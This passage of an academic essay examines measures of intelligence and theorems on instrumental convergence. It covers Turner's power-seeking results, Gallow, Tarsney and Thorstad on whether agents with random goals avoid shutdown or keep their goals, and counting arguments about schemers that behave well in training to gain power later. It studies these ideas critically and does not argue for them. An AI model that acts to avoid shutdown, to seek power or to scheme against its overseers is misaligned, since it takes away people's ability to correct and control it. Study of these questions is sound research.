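Chollet, whose case against general intelligence rested partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, later proposed a way to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors (any knowledge it starts with) and experience into skill at tasks it has not seen before. If two people start with the same knowledge, and one wins at a new card game after three rounds while the other needs three hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure. A system that wins because its programmer built in the strategy gets little credit.

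His test, ARC, uses visual puzzles meant to be new to everyone who takes it. The only prior knowledge they require is the "Core Knowledge" that humans have from birth, including basic ideas of number and geometry. A later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive environment, counts the actions the system needs to solve it, and compares that count with human performance.

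This approach makes the prior explicit, which is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that anyone can measure generalization at all. It is also hard to show that two systems start with the same knowledge when one has trained on much of the internet. Hernández-Orallo notes that Chollet's definition draws on algorithmic information theory but that the test doesn't use the theory; its designers made most of the puzzles by hand and used human performance to set their difficulty.

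Scores also depend on what counts as the agent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in December 2026, but only with a special setup.

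### Relative or useless

The argument that no measure of universal intelligence can be neutral is correct, and Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality supports a strong version of it. The result implies that if two policies' expected rewards differ in some computable environment, each policy does better than the other in at least one environment. For any such pair, we can therefore make either policy score higher overall by choosing a universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on an environment where that policy does better.

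The measure can still be useful even though it depends on a choice of weights, as many useful measures do. Suppose a hybrid car uses 4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres in town and 6 on the motorway, while a diesel uses 7 and 5. For someone who drives 80 percent of her kilometres in town, the hybrid averages 4.4 litres and the diesel 6.6. For someone who drives 20 percent in town, the figures are 5.6 and 5.4. Which car uses less fuel depends on how much of the driving is in town, and each driver can work out which is better for her.

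The Legg and Hutter measure is relative in the same way, and nobody knows the right mix of environments. Its weights are informative to the extent that they match how likely an agent is to face each environment, and the formula doesn't ensure this. AIXI's top score is also less impressive than it sounds, because AIXI is defined as the agent that does best under its own prior.

In practice, we can try several reasonable priors and see which comparisons hold under all of them. With all three of Hernández-Orallo's reference models, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle harder questions than any of the other eleven systems, though its lead over Claude Opus 5 was only one bit when Phi-4 was the reference. This agreement is better evidence of a real difference than any single score. The order of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite depends on the reference model, so it remains undecided until someone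 gives a reason to prefer one.

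## Convergent goals when final goals are drawn at random

Predictions about an unknown agent depend on the prior over its goals, just as intelligence scores depend on the weight given to each environment. But some results about random goals hold for a large family of priors, and they support part of Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom lists five things he considers useful for a wide range of final goals and situations: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

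The inference ignores what an agent would have to give up in the pursuit. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

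Bostrom accepts that instrumental reasons can fail in this way. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent that competes with equals, or that has no easy way to get resources, may also find that gathering more of them isn't worthwhile. But Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to keep expanding, because one successful self-copying space probe could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made them, if it had no better use for those resources.

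Gallow is wary of the general claim that costs fall as intelligence rises. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. His argument has less force for investments like Bostrom's probes, because the agent ends up with more of everything it used except time.

Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Formal models settle this by assuming that an agent picks whichever action has the highest expected value, judged by its own goal. We can then count the goals for which each action is best.

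### Shuffling rewards in a fixed environment

In a simple example, an agent faces a box with a lamp inside. The agent first presses On or Off and can't change this choice later. It then presses one of two buttons, left or right, ten times. If it chose On, the left button shows a red light and the right button a green one. If it chose Off, the box stays dark whatever the agent presses.

Suppose the agent's goal assigns rewards of 5, 3 and 1 to the three displays, and the agent adds up its rewards over the ten steps. Its best plan is to show the display with the highest reward at every step. There are six ways to assign the rewards.

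| Dark | Red | Green | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | On |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | On |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | On |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | On |

These six goals form an *orbit*, the set of all goals we can get from one goal by shuffling its values among the outcomes. On is best for four of them and Off is best for two.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this result. They hold the environment fixed and vary only the reward function. In every orbit, they show, the action with more options is strictly better for at least as many goals as the action with fewer options is. Goals for which the two actions are equally good count for neither side, so the action with more options is at least as good for at least half of the goals in every orbit.

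The proof pairs each goal that makes Off strictly better with one that makes On strictly better. If a goal makes Off strictly better, dark must have the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of dark and red gives another goal in the same orbit, for which On is strictly better. Different goals stay different after the swap, so On is strictly better for at least as many goals as Off is. On is also better for the goals that give green the highest reward, which are not among these pairs.

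In general, the theorem applies when some swap of states turns every future open after one action into a future open after the other. It also requires limits on which of these states the agent can reach by other routes. Since the result holds in every orbit, it holds for any prior that gives equal probability to all goals within an orbit, however the prior divides probability between orbits.

The condition is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the places where it can end up have to match. Suppose a robot can stay forever in any of 1,000 states, or let its operators switch it off for good. If all the rewards are different, being off is best in only one of every 1,001 ways of shuffling the rewards.

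Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but not its score. In one position, going left means immediate death, while the other directions allow thousands of long-run patterns of behavior. Under most reward functions, it is therefore better not to go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's score. The result is about where an agent settles, not every place it passes through. Most goals give a robot no reason to stay in the middle of a room forever, but it may still cross the middle on its way somewhere else, which it can't do with a permanent shutdown.

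They also define an agent's *power* in a state as the reward per step it could get from then on by acting optimally, averaged over goals. If each display's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent with a dark box has a power of 1/2, and an agent with a lit box has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. However, an action that increases power isn't always best for most goals, because power averages over goals rather than counting them. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

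The theorem depends on the agent caring about later rewards. If the agent cares only about its next reward and two actions lead to different states, neither action has an advantage under independent random rewards, even if one leads to a dead end. The theorem also covers only perfectly optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem doesn't address whether real agents' goals resemble random ones, and Thorstad argues that such theorems fail to establish convergence strong enough to support fears about power-seeking AI.

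### One box and three kinds of goal

How often On is best depends on which outcomes a goal can assign different values to. If each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every outcome is equally likely to be the best, so we can find how often On is best by counting outcomes.

If the goal concerns the whole sequence of displays, Off leads to one outcome, ten steps of darkness. On leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, one for each sequence of red and green lights. If only the last display counts, On leads to two possible outcomes. But a goal could also distinguish between the buttons pressed, and the agent might value pressing left, left and then right even in the dark. Off then leads to 1,024 possible outcomes as well.

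| What the goal distinguishes | Outcomes after Off | Outcomes after On | Probability that On is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every display | 1 | 1,024 | 1024/1025 |
| The last display only | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Every display and every button pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner has since described convergence as strong for goals about everything the agent observes, moderate for goals about states, and absent for goals about everything the agent observes and every action it takes. An optimal agent with a random goal of the last kind would seem to press buttons at random.

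An agent that adds up fixed rewards shows its favourite display at every step, so the goals with rewards of 5, 3 and 1 behave like goals about the last display. With twenty steps, On leads to more than a million sequences, but such goals still favour On only two times in three. Adding up rewards therefore makes convergence much weaker than it would be for arbitrary goals about what the agent sees.

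The probabilities are the same under any prior that makes each outcome equally likely to be the single best one, even if the values aren't independent. But they depend on how finely the model separates outcomes. If the box had a screen that listed every button pressed, the agent's observations would include the presses. Off would then lead to 1,024 observable sequences, and the strong convergence in the first row would disappear.

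The absence of convergence in the last row also depends on the agent being able to keep pressing buttons in the dark. If the agent were really switched off, it couldn't press anything, so only one history would follow. Even goals that distinguish between actions would then favour On with probability 1024/1025. A model of shutdown therefore has to specify whether the agent loses only its effect on the world or also its ability to act.

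### Why the search theorem does not make the two actions equal

No-free-lunch theorems and Turner's theorem both rely on shuffling. An orbit, which consists of a function and all its shuffled versions, is one of the classes from the search theorem. It is closed under permutation, so all search methods perform equally well on it, but On still does better than Off.

The two results are compatible because the search theorem compares methods that make the same number of queries. It does not imply that one query is as good as many. An agent that can foresee the results of its actions is like a searcher who looks up every value within reach and keeps the best. If the goal assigns a value to every display, the agent has 1,024 values to choose from after pressing On and one after pressing Off.

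Two actions are equally good across an orbit if some shuffle swaps all the futures open after one with all the futures open after the other. Such a shuffle exists when goals distinguish every button pressed, since we can pair each of the 1,024 histories that begin with Off with one that begins with On. A fixed environment usually has no such symmetry, because some actions leave more outcomes open than others.

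Shuffling the environment also restores equality. Suppose the switches are labelled A and B and could be wired either way round. Of the six goals with rewards of 5, 3 and 1, A is the best choice for four under one wiring and for two under the other, so it is best in six of the twelve cases. The agent, which knows the wiring, still usually keeps the lamp available, but an observer who doesn't know the wiring can't predict which switch the agent will press.

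The same limit applies to Bostrom's list. To predict that an unknown agent will seek money, we need to know that money gives an agent more options in the world where it acts. We learn this from experience, not from drawing goals at random, so it depends on an inductive bias like any other conclusion about how the world works.

The theorem answers one version of the objection that for any goal survival serves, there is another that survival defeats. In the box, swapping the value of a goal's best sequence with that of darkness turns any goal that favours On into a counterpart that favours Off. If goals concern every display and all values differ, each goal that favours Off is the counterpart of 1,024 goals that favour On, so the counterparts are far fewer. Someone could still reject the prior that gives every goal in an orbit the same weight, but would then have to argue about which goals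 are likely.

### Chess with random scores

A chess program usually looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score and its opponent the lowest. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. A program that looked only one move ahead played at random. But play improved rapidly as the program looked further ahead, even though the scores contained no information about chess.

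For example, suppose White looks two moves ahead and has two moves to choose from. One leaves Black two replies and the other leaves Black four. Each of the six resulting positions gets a random score, and Black will choose the lowest score. The lowest of the six scores is among the four replies with probability 4/6, and White avoids the move that allows it, so two times in three White picks the move that leaves Black only two replies. At the next level, White chooses the highest score, so positions that give White more moves tend to look better.

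Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, prove a general result of this kind for game trees in which, after any given first move, all positions at the same depth offer equally many moves. Suppose first move A never leaves Black with more choices than first move B does, never leaves White with fewer, and differs from B at some depth. A program with random scores is then more likely to choose A than B. If every position offers the same number of moves, the program is equally likely to choose any first move.

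The theorem explains why the program gains *mobility*, or freedom to move, but not why it plays better chess. Mobility would also have to help in chess, and an earlier analysis of grandmaster games found that it correlates strongly with winning. Levene and Fenner prove that looking at least two moves further ahead helps, assuming that good moves lead to much more freedom for White and much less for Black. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always help.

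According to Levene and Fenner, Beal and Smith let the weaker program recognize finished games as far ahead as its opponent could, so that the deeper program would not win simply because it saw checkmates sooner.

In *An Answer*, Beal (1994) predicted the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but saw Go as a difficult case. The number of available moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points on the board, which is the same for both players and shrinks steadily. Random scores might therefore give no advantage. Beal expected one to appear if the program also counted captured stones, but he had not tested this.

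These experiments resemble the example of the box with the lamp, but differ in two ways. The chess program has an opponent, so it gains by reducing the opponent's options as well as by keeping its own. Levene and Fenner's model also scores the same position separately for each route by which the program can reach it. In this respect its scores resemble goals about whole histories, for which the box example gave the strongest convergence.

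### Single plans and sets of plans

Gallow's results look less favourable to Bostrom at first. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents her desires by a number for each way the world could be, including what she does. He assumes that the numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If she has n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being her best, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

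He nevertheless finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome, and two others are even gambles, each between two outcomes of its own. If Sia's values follow a normal distribution, the guaranteed outcome is best about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent. A gamble's value is the average of its two outcomes' values, which makes it less likely to be extreme, so the guaranteed outcome is also the most likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining technology or resources generally leaves less to chance, and thinks that improving one's own mind may leave more to chance.

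Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can change them before choosing between two prizes, and that the new desires would make her pick the second prize. If she keeps her present desires, she can pick whichever prize she now prefers. Keeping them leaves two outcomes open and changing them leaves one, so if the values of the three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

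The remaining bias is towards acts that lead to more choices. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so she will probably wait. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a later version of the paper, Gallow reports the same three biases.

He still concludes that random desires do not make choices that promote survival, technology or resources more likely than not. On LessWrong, an online forum where he posted the draft, a reader objected that his result about pairs compares single plans, when the question is whether the best plan belongs to a certain set. In the box example, if we compare ten steps of darkness with any one sequence of lights, such as ten steps of red, a random goal is equally likely to prefer either. But the best of all the plans has a 1,024 in 1,025 chance of beginning with On.

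Gallow replied that plans for gaining power are subject to two opposing biases. There are more such plans, which makes it likelier that one of them is best, but they may leave more to chance, which makes each one less likely to be best. He did not know which bias would be stronger in a realistic case. The reader is right about which comparison matters, and Gallow's own example of the ten prizes relies on it. But his reply correctly implies that we can't settle the matter just by counting plans when their results are uncertain.

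The reader then described a case without either bias. An agent can spend a million steps making small changes to the world, or spend one step on better technology and the rest making changes ten times as large. The number of available actions stays the same and nothing is left to chance. Whether technology helps then depends on how goals treat similar outcomes. Suppose an agent can walk one kilometre east or west, or fetch a bicycle and ride ten kilometres east or west. Fetching the bicycle is best only half the time if the values of the four destinations are drawn independently, but always best if the goal is to get as far as possible in one direction. The reader had suggested drawing goals from a Gaussian process, a standard way to generate random functions, because it can give similar outcomes similar values. Gallow assumes that the values of outcomes are independent, which rules out any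 such link between them.

Gallow also warns that a bias towards more choices need not favour survival. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With normally distributed values and at most two rounds, she plays at least once about 64 percent of the time, because two of her three plans begin by playing. This isn't a counterexample to Turner's theorem, since the safe option here leads to a single outcome. A real agent that stayed alive would usually have further choices to make. The case shows that we have to count the options in the actual decision, because a choice described as safe may not leave more of them open.

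### Options that power does not rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent with a random goal chooses between two situations. A way of ranking situations is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses it with probability 1.

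Tarsney draws random goals from any prior that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any region of possible goals, and gives probability zero to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. His agents maximize expected utility, and in each situation they choose from a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes.

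If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, preferring the first is strictly convergent. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and let happen what would have happened if it had died. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Absolute convergence requires a situation that improves the agent's prospects whichever outcomes it prefers. Suppose that in one situation three outcomes are equally likely. In another, the agent can also raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which lowers the others to 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes will choose the second situation, and may accept some risk to reach it. If one outcome is worth 1 to the agent and the others nothing, it will accept up to a one in three chance of getting nothing. Tarsney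 suggests that resources such as money, energy or computing power may resemble this case, though he acknowledges that the comparison is idealized.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither description fits them exactly. Turner's approach covers more cases by allowing a shuffle. Tarsney proves that this version gives weak convergence, but it does not always give strict convergence. In his example, going up gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first exchanges the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the second gives outcome 2 probability 2/3 and the other two outcomes 1/6 each. The second lottery helps only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down without it. So although going down offers more lotteries,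 an agent still goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which happens half the time.

Tarsney also proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected value of the best choice in each situation for two kinds of agent.

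| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

However the outcomes are shuffled, every goal in the first agent's orbit favours ruling out an outcome, and every goal in the second agent's orbit favours making one more likely. A prior that treats all outcomes alike can put nearly all its weight near either orbit. Unless we know which sort of goal is more common, we can't predict which situation a random agent will choose, and we can't learn this from a measure of power that ignores goals.

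The search theorem has no such gap. All search methods perform equally well on average within each class, so the weights of the classes don't matter. For actions, the weights of the orbits can matter, because one action may do better than another within an orbit, and the better action can differ from orbit to orbit.

A similar reversal appears in Levene and Fenner's work on chess. In one of their examples, White chooses between two moves. The first leaves Black two replies, and White then has three moves. The second leaves Black one reply, and White then has two moves. Neither is better for White's mobility at every step. The program is slightly more likely to choose the first move if the random scores can take only two values, but more likely to choose the second if they can take three or more.

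Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. In his model, almost any agent wants such power unless it already expects a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get it. But an agent among many others of similar strength will mostly face tradeoffs, such as giving up a quiet life for a small chance of greater influence, and the ranking may not predict its choice.

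One person's power in this sense also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person would have the power to get her choice only if the others couldn't block it.

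## Which goals real agents are likely to have

The results about random goals assume a prior that treats all outcomes alike. Evolution, designers and training processes favor some outcomes over others, so the results apply to real agents only if these processes produce goals that resemble shuffled ones. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* denies any intrinsic relationship between an agent's intelligence and its final goals. As Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguments for catastrophic risk use the thesis to deny that training a very capable system guarantees any particular goal, such as human welfare. But the thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent could have, so it doesn't show that real agents' goals resemble shuffled ones. For example, it allows for a brilliant agent that only counts grains of sand, without implying how likely anyone is to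 build one.

### Counting depends on the description

A claim about "most goals" is incomplete unless it specifies how the goals are picked. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) argues that "random" has no meaning until we know the process that does the picking, and uses Bertrand's paradox to show why. The puzzle asks how likely a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point along that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

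Thorstad uses an example based on Turner's theorem to show how much the description matters. An agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or a state in which it stays shut down forever. The theorem favours the rooms. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, so the theorem now favours entering it.

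We can do the same to the box with the lamp by letting the agent stay in any of 998 dreams if it presses Off, while pressing On still offers only a red light and a green one. If the agent cares about where it ends up and values all 1,000 outcomes differently, Off is best for 99.8 percent of shuffled goals.

Thorstad argues that if most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, we can't infer much from counting states, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on such a count.

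The claim that the agent would value the dreams similarly is more plausible, and it matters outside Dreamland too. If all 998 dreams have the same value, they count as one outcome, and Off is best only one time in three. But an agent may be just as indifferent to most differences between states of the outside world. For example, a robot whose goal is a clean floor may have no preference about how the dust lies in the bin. We can't learn how many of these differences matter to an agent by counting states.

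### Shuffled goals and actual agents

Thorstad also argues that we can't predict how a given agent will behave from facts about shuffled goals. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but he acts on the values he has, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had the swapped ones.

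If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime is the best act in most shuffles. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and helping is best in only six. With 99 crimes on the list, helping would be best in one shuffle out of a hundred, but a longer list of crimes doesn't make Thorstad more dangerous.

Thorstad suggests that, on the most charitable reading, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given an agent the shuffled values. Whether this is true depends on how training works, and Turner's model does not include training. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent would reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

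That expectation also needs evidence, because an agent can know what people value without valuing it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understands the objection, but a reply in conversation is weaker evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a task.

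Thorstad's remaining objection is that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which goes well beyond avoiding shutdown. He has plenty of use for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales, also has a reason to seek power in Turner's sense.

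### Goals built from a few features

The way people specify goals suggests a more realistic prior. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a football program gets points for touchdowns. Turner has pointed out that such goals depend on a few observed features, and that nobody would write most shuffled versions of them. A shuffled goal might give a high reward for one arrangement of the dots and a low reward for a nearly identical one, with no rule behind the difference. The set of goals that people specify is therefore not closed under permutation, and neither are most sets of practical search problems.

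Convergence can be stronger or weaker when goals depend on features of outcomes. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to reach two places or right to reach three. If each place has its own independent value, going right is best three times in five. Now suppose the goal depends only on the shape that marks each place, and the left has only triangles while the right has a circle and a star. Going right is then best two times in three.

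For the box with the lamp, suppose the agent is equally likely to like or dislike each feature, independently of the others, and that darkness has neither colour.

| What the goal depends on | Probability that On is best |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 1/2 |
| A separate value for dark, red and green | 2/3 |
| The presence of red light and of green light | 3/4 |

The box is the same in every row. In the last row, Off is best only if the agent dislikes both colours, which happens one time in four.

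Shuffling features can also be uninformative. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and gets a reward at the end for the resources it holds, weighted by type. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw everything away. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. Shuffling the weights among the resources never turns one kind of agent into the other, so the result depends on whether positive or negative weights are more common. Designers usually reward players for having resources, so we can expect most such agents to gather them, but this conclusion comes from knowing what designers want rather than from counting goals.

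### Goals with short descriptions

Another option is to give simpler goals more weight, as Solomonoff induction does with patterns. Rohin Shah, who co-authored the 2021 theorem, at first argued that this would leave the conclusion mostly intact. A short program can shuffle which outcomes a goal rewards, so for each goal that favours shutdown, there should be N goals that favour survival and are more complex by at most a small constant. If N is large, the survival goals would have most of the weight.

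A reader objected that a program for a particular variant has to specify which variant it is. Naming one of N variants takes about log₂ N bits, which divides each variant's weight by N, so their total weight is about the same as if there were only one.

In the box example, suppose each goal is to bring about one exact outcome, either ten steps of darkness or one of the 1,024 sequences of red and green. We write darkness as "0" and each sequence of lights as "1" followed by ten bits. Darkness then has a weight of 1/2, and each sequence of lights has a weight of 1/2,048, so the sequences together also have a weight of 1/2. On is therefore best with probability 1/2, compared with 1,024/1,025 when all outcomes have equal weight. We could restore the higher figure by using a language that gives all 1,025 outcomes names of the same length, so the choice of language matters here as it does for measures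 of intelligence.

Shah accepted the objection and made a weaker claim instead, that survival goals would be at worst slightly less probable than shutdown goals. The reader replied that the constant isn't small. To find a suitable shuffle, the program needs a description of the whole environment, which takes far more than 100 bits even in a very simple case. Each bit halves the guaranteed weight, so 100 bits would reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Shah then retracted the original claim. Turner had made a similar mistake in a published argument, and added a correction saying that the guarantee weakens as environments become more complex.

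The odds favoring survival goals over shutdown goals also have an upper limit. Adding code that swaps the value of the best outcome with the value of darkness turns any program for a survival goal into a program for a shutdown goal. If the added code takes c bits, shutdown goals have at least 1/2ᶜ of the total weight of survival goals, however many sequences of lights there are. But if c is 200, the limit is about 10⁶⁰ to 1, which excludes very little.

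A simplicity prior therefore neither establishes convergence nor rules it out. The prediction depends on which goals are simple in the chosen language. In English, for example, "keep the light on" and "keep the light off" are about equally short.

### Goals that depend on a setting

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It covers any procedure that makes decisions according to an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from death to survival if some way of shuffling the setting turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival. If n different shuffles do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among the shuffled versions of any given setting, at least n times as many lead to survival as to death.

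In the simplest example, Pac-Man chooses among a ghost, a cherry and an apple, and the count is the same as for dark, red and green in the box with the lamp. The theorem also covers a Pac-Man that picks an outcome at random, but not one that heads for the ghost regardless of its setting.

A learner's ability affects how retargetable it is. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change in the rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms can get either the key in the first room or a sword in another room. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents under most reward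 functions.

But people choose the settings. Most positions on an oven's dial turn it on, yet most ovens are off most of the time because their owners choose the one off position. The theorem counts settings within an allowed set, but someone still has to specify which settings belong in that set and how often people use each one. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that people will build agents with harmful goals, and may not be concerning if an agent shares human interests.

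In May 2023, Turner added a note to one of his earlier posts on convergence. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called them practically irrelevant to making AI safe. His main reason was that the post treated reward functions as goals. In the usual training methods, reward determines how a network's weights change. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting becomes more likely to sit, but it may come to value the biscuit, its owner's approval or nothing beyond the habit. Similarly, a network rewarded for winning games may not have winning or reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote to their paper, and speculated only that different reward functions would lead to different internal goals.

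Turner's criticism doesn't dispute the mathematics, but it means we can't infer what most trained agents will do from what is true of most reward functions. We also need to know what goals training produces. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model's values come mostly from the people who wrote its training texts, and that these texts express a great diversity of goals, in contrast to the usual picture of an agent with one overriding goal. If that is right, our prior over a model's goals should resemble the range of human aims more than a random assignment of rewards to outcomes. It would still include some convergence, since most people want money and prefer to stay alive, but it would also include the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. However, the texts also describe tyrants, and because they express such diverse values, they don't settle which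 ones a model will act on.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

A different argument is based on counting the goals compatible with good behavior in training. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes this argument for *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, but a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

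Neural networks can learn to add pairs of numbers they have not seen in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the argument about schemers by showing that the same reasoning would predict otherwise. Their example is a network that researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,000,000 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for almost every other pair, so by the schemer argument's reasoning, training should produce a network that cannot add.

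Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, though ordinary training avoids them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to behave this way, and these networks scored near-perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well.

The parody is essentially a no-free-lunch theorem, which networks escape because they have an inductive bias. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a bare count of goals predicts little. However, they also put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and showing that an argument for scheming fails is not enough to support such a low figure. They argue briefly that networks' known biases count against scheming, but we would need much more evidence about those biases to justify their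 estimate.

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A short specification leaves many bits free, and each way of filling them in counts separately. On this view, a proper count gives simple functions more weight, so it predicts that networks will learn to add. Another participant in the discussion asks what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, most possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

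Byrnes also argues that almost every goal fits the training data, since a schemer with any goal would give the right answers. But an astronomical number of functions also fit the 992 sums, so this alone does not distinguish learning a goal from learning to add. The important difference may be that the simplest rule that fits the sums is addition, which is the rule people want, while the simplest goal that fits a training process need not be the one its designers intended.

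Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Both results depend on which rule was simple for the network and which rules the data excluded. Countless other rules fitted the episodes with the moved coin, but the agent didn't learn them. The agent was much too simple to scheme, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether more varied training would exclude a schemer's goals.

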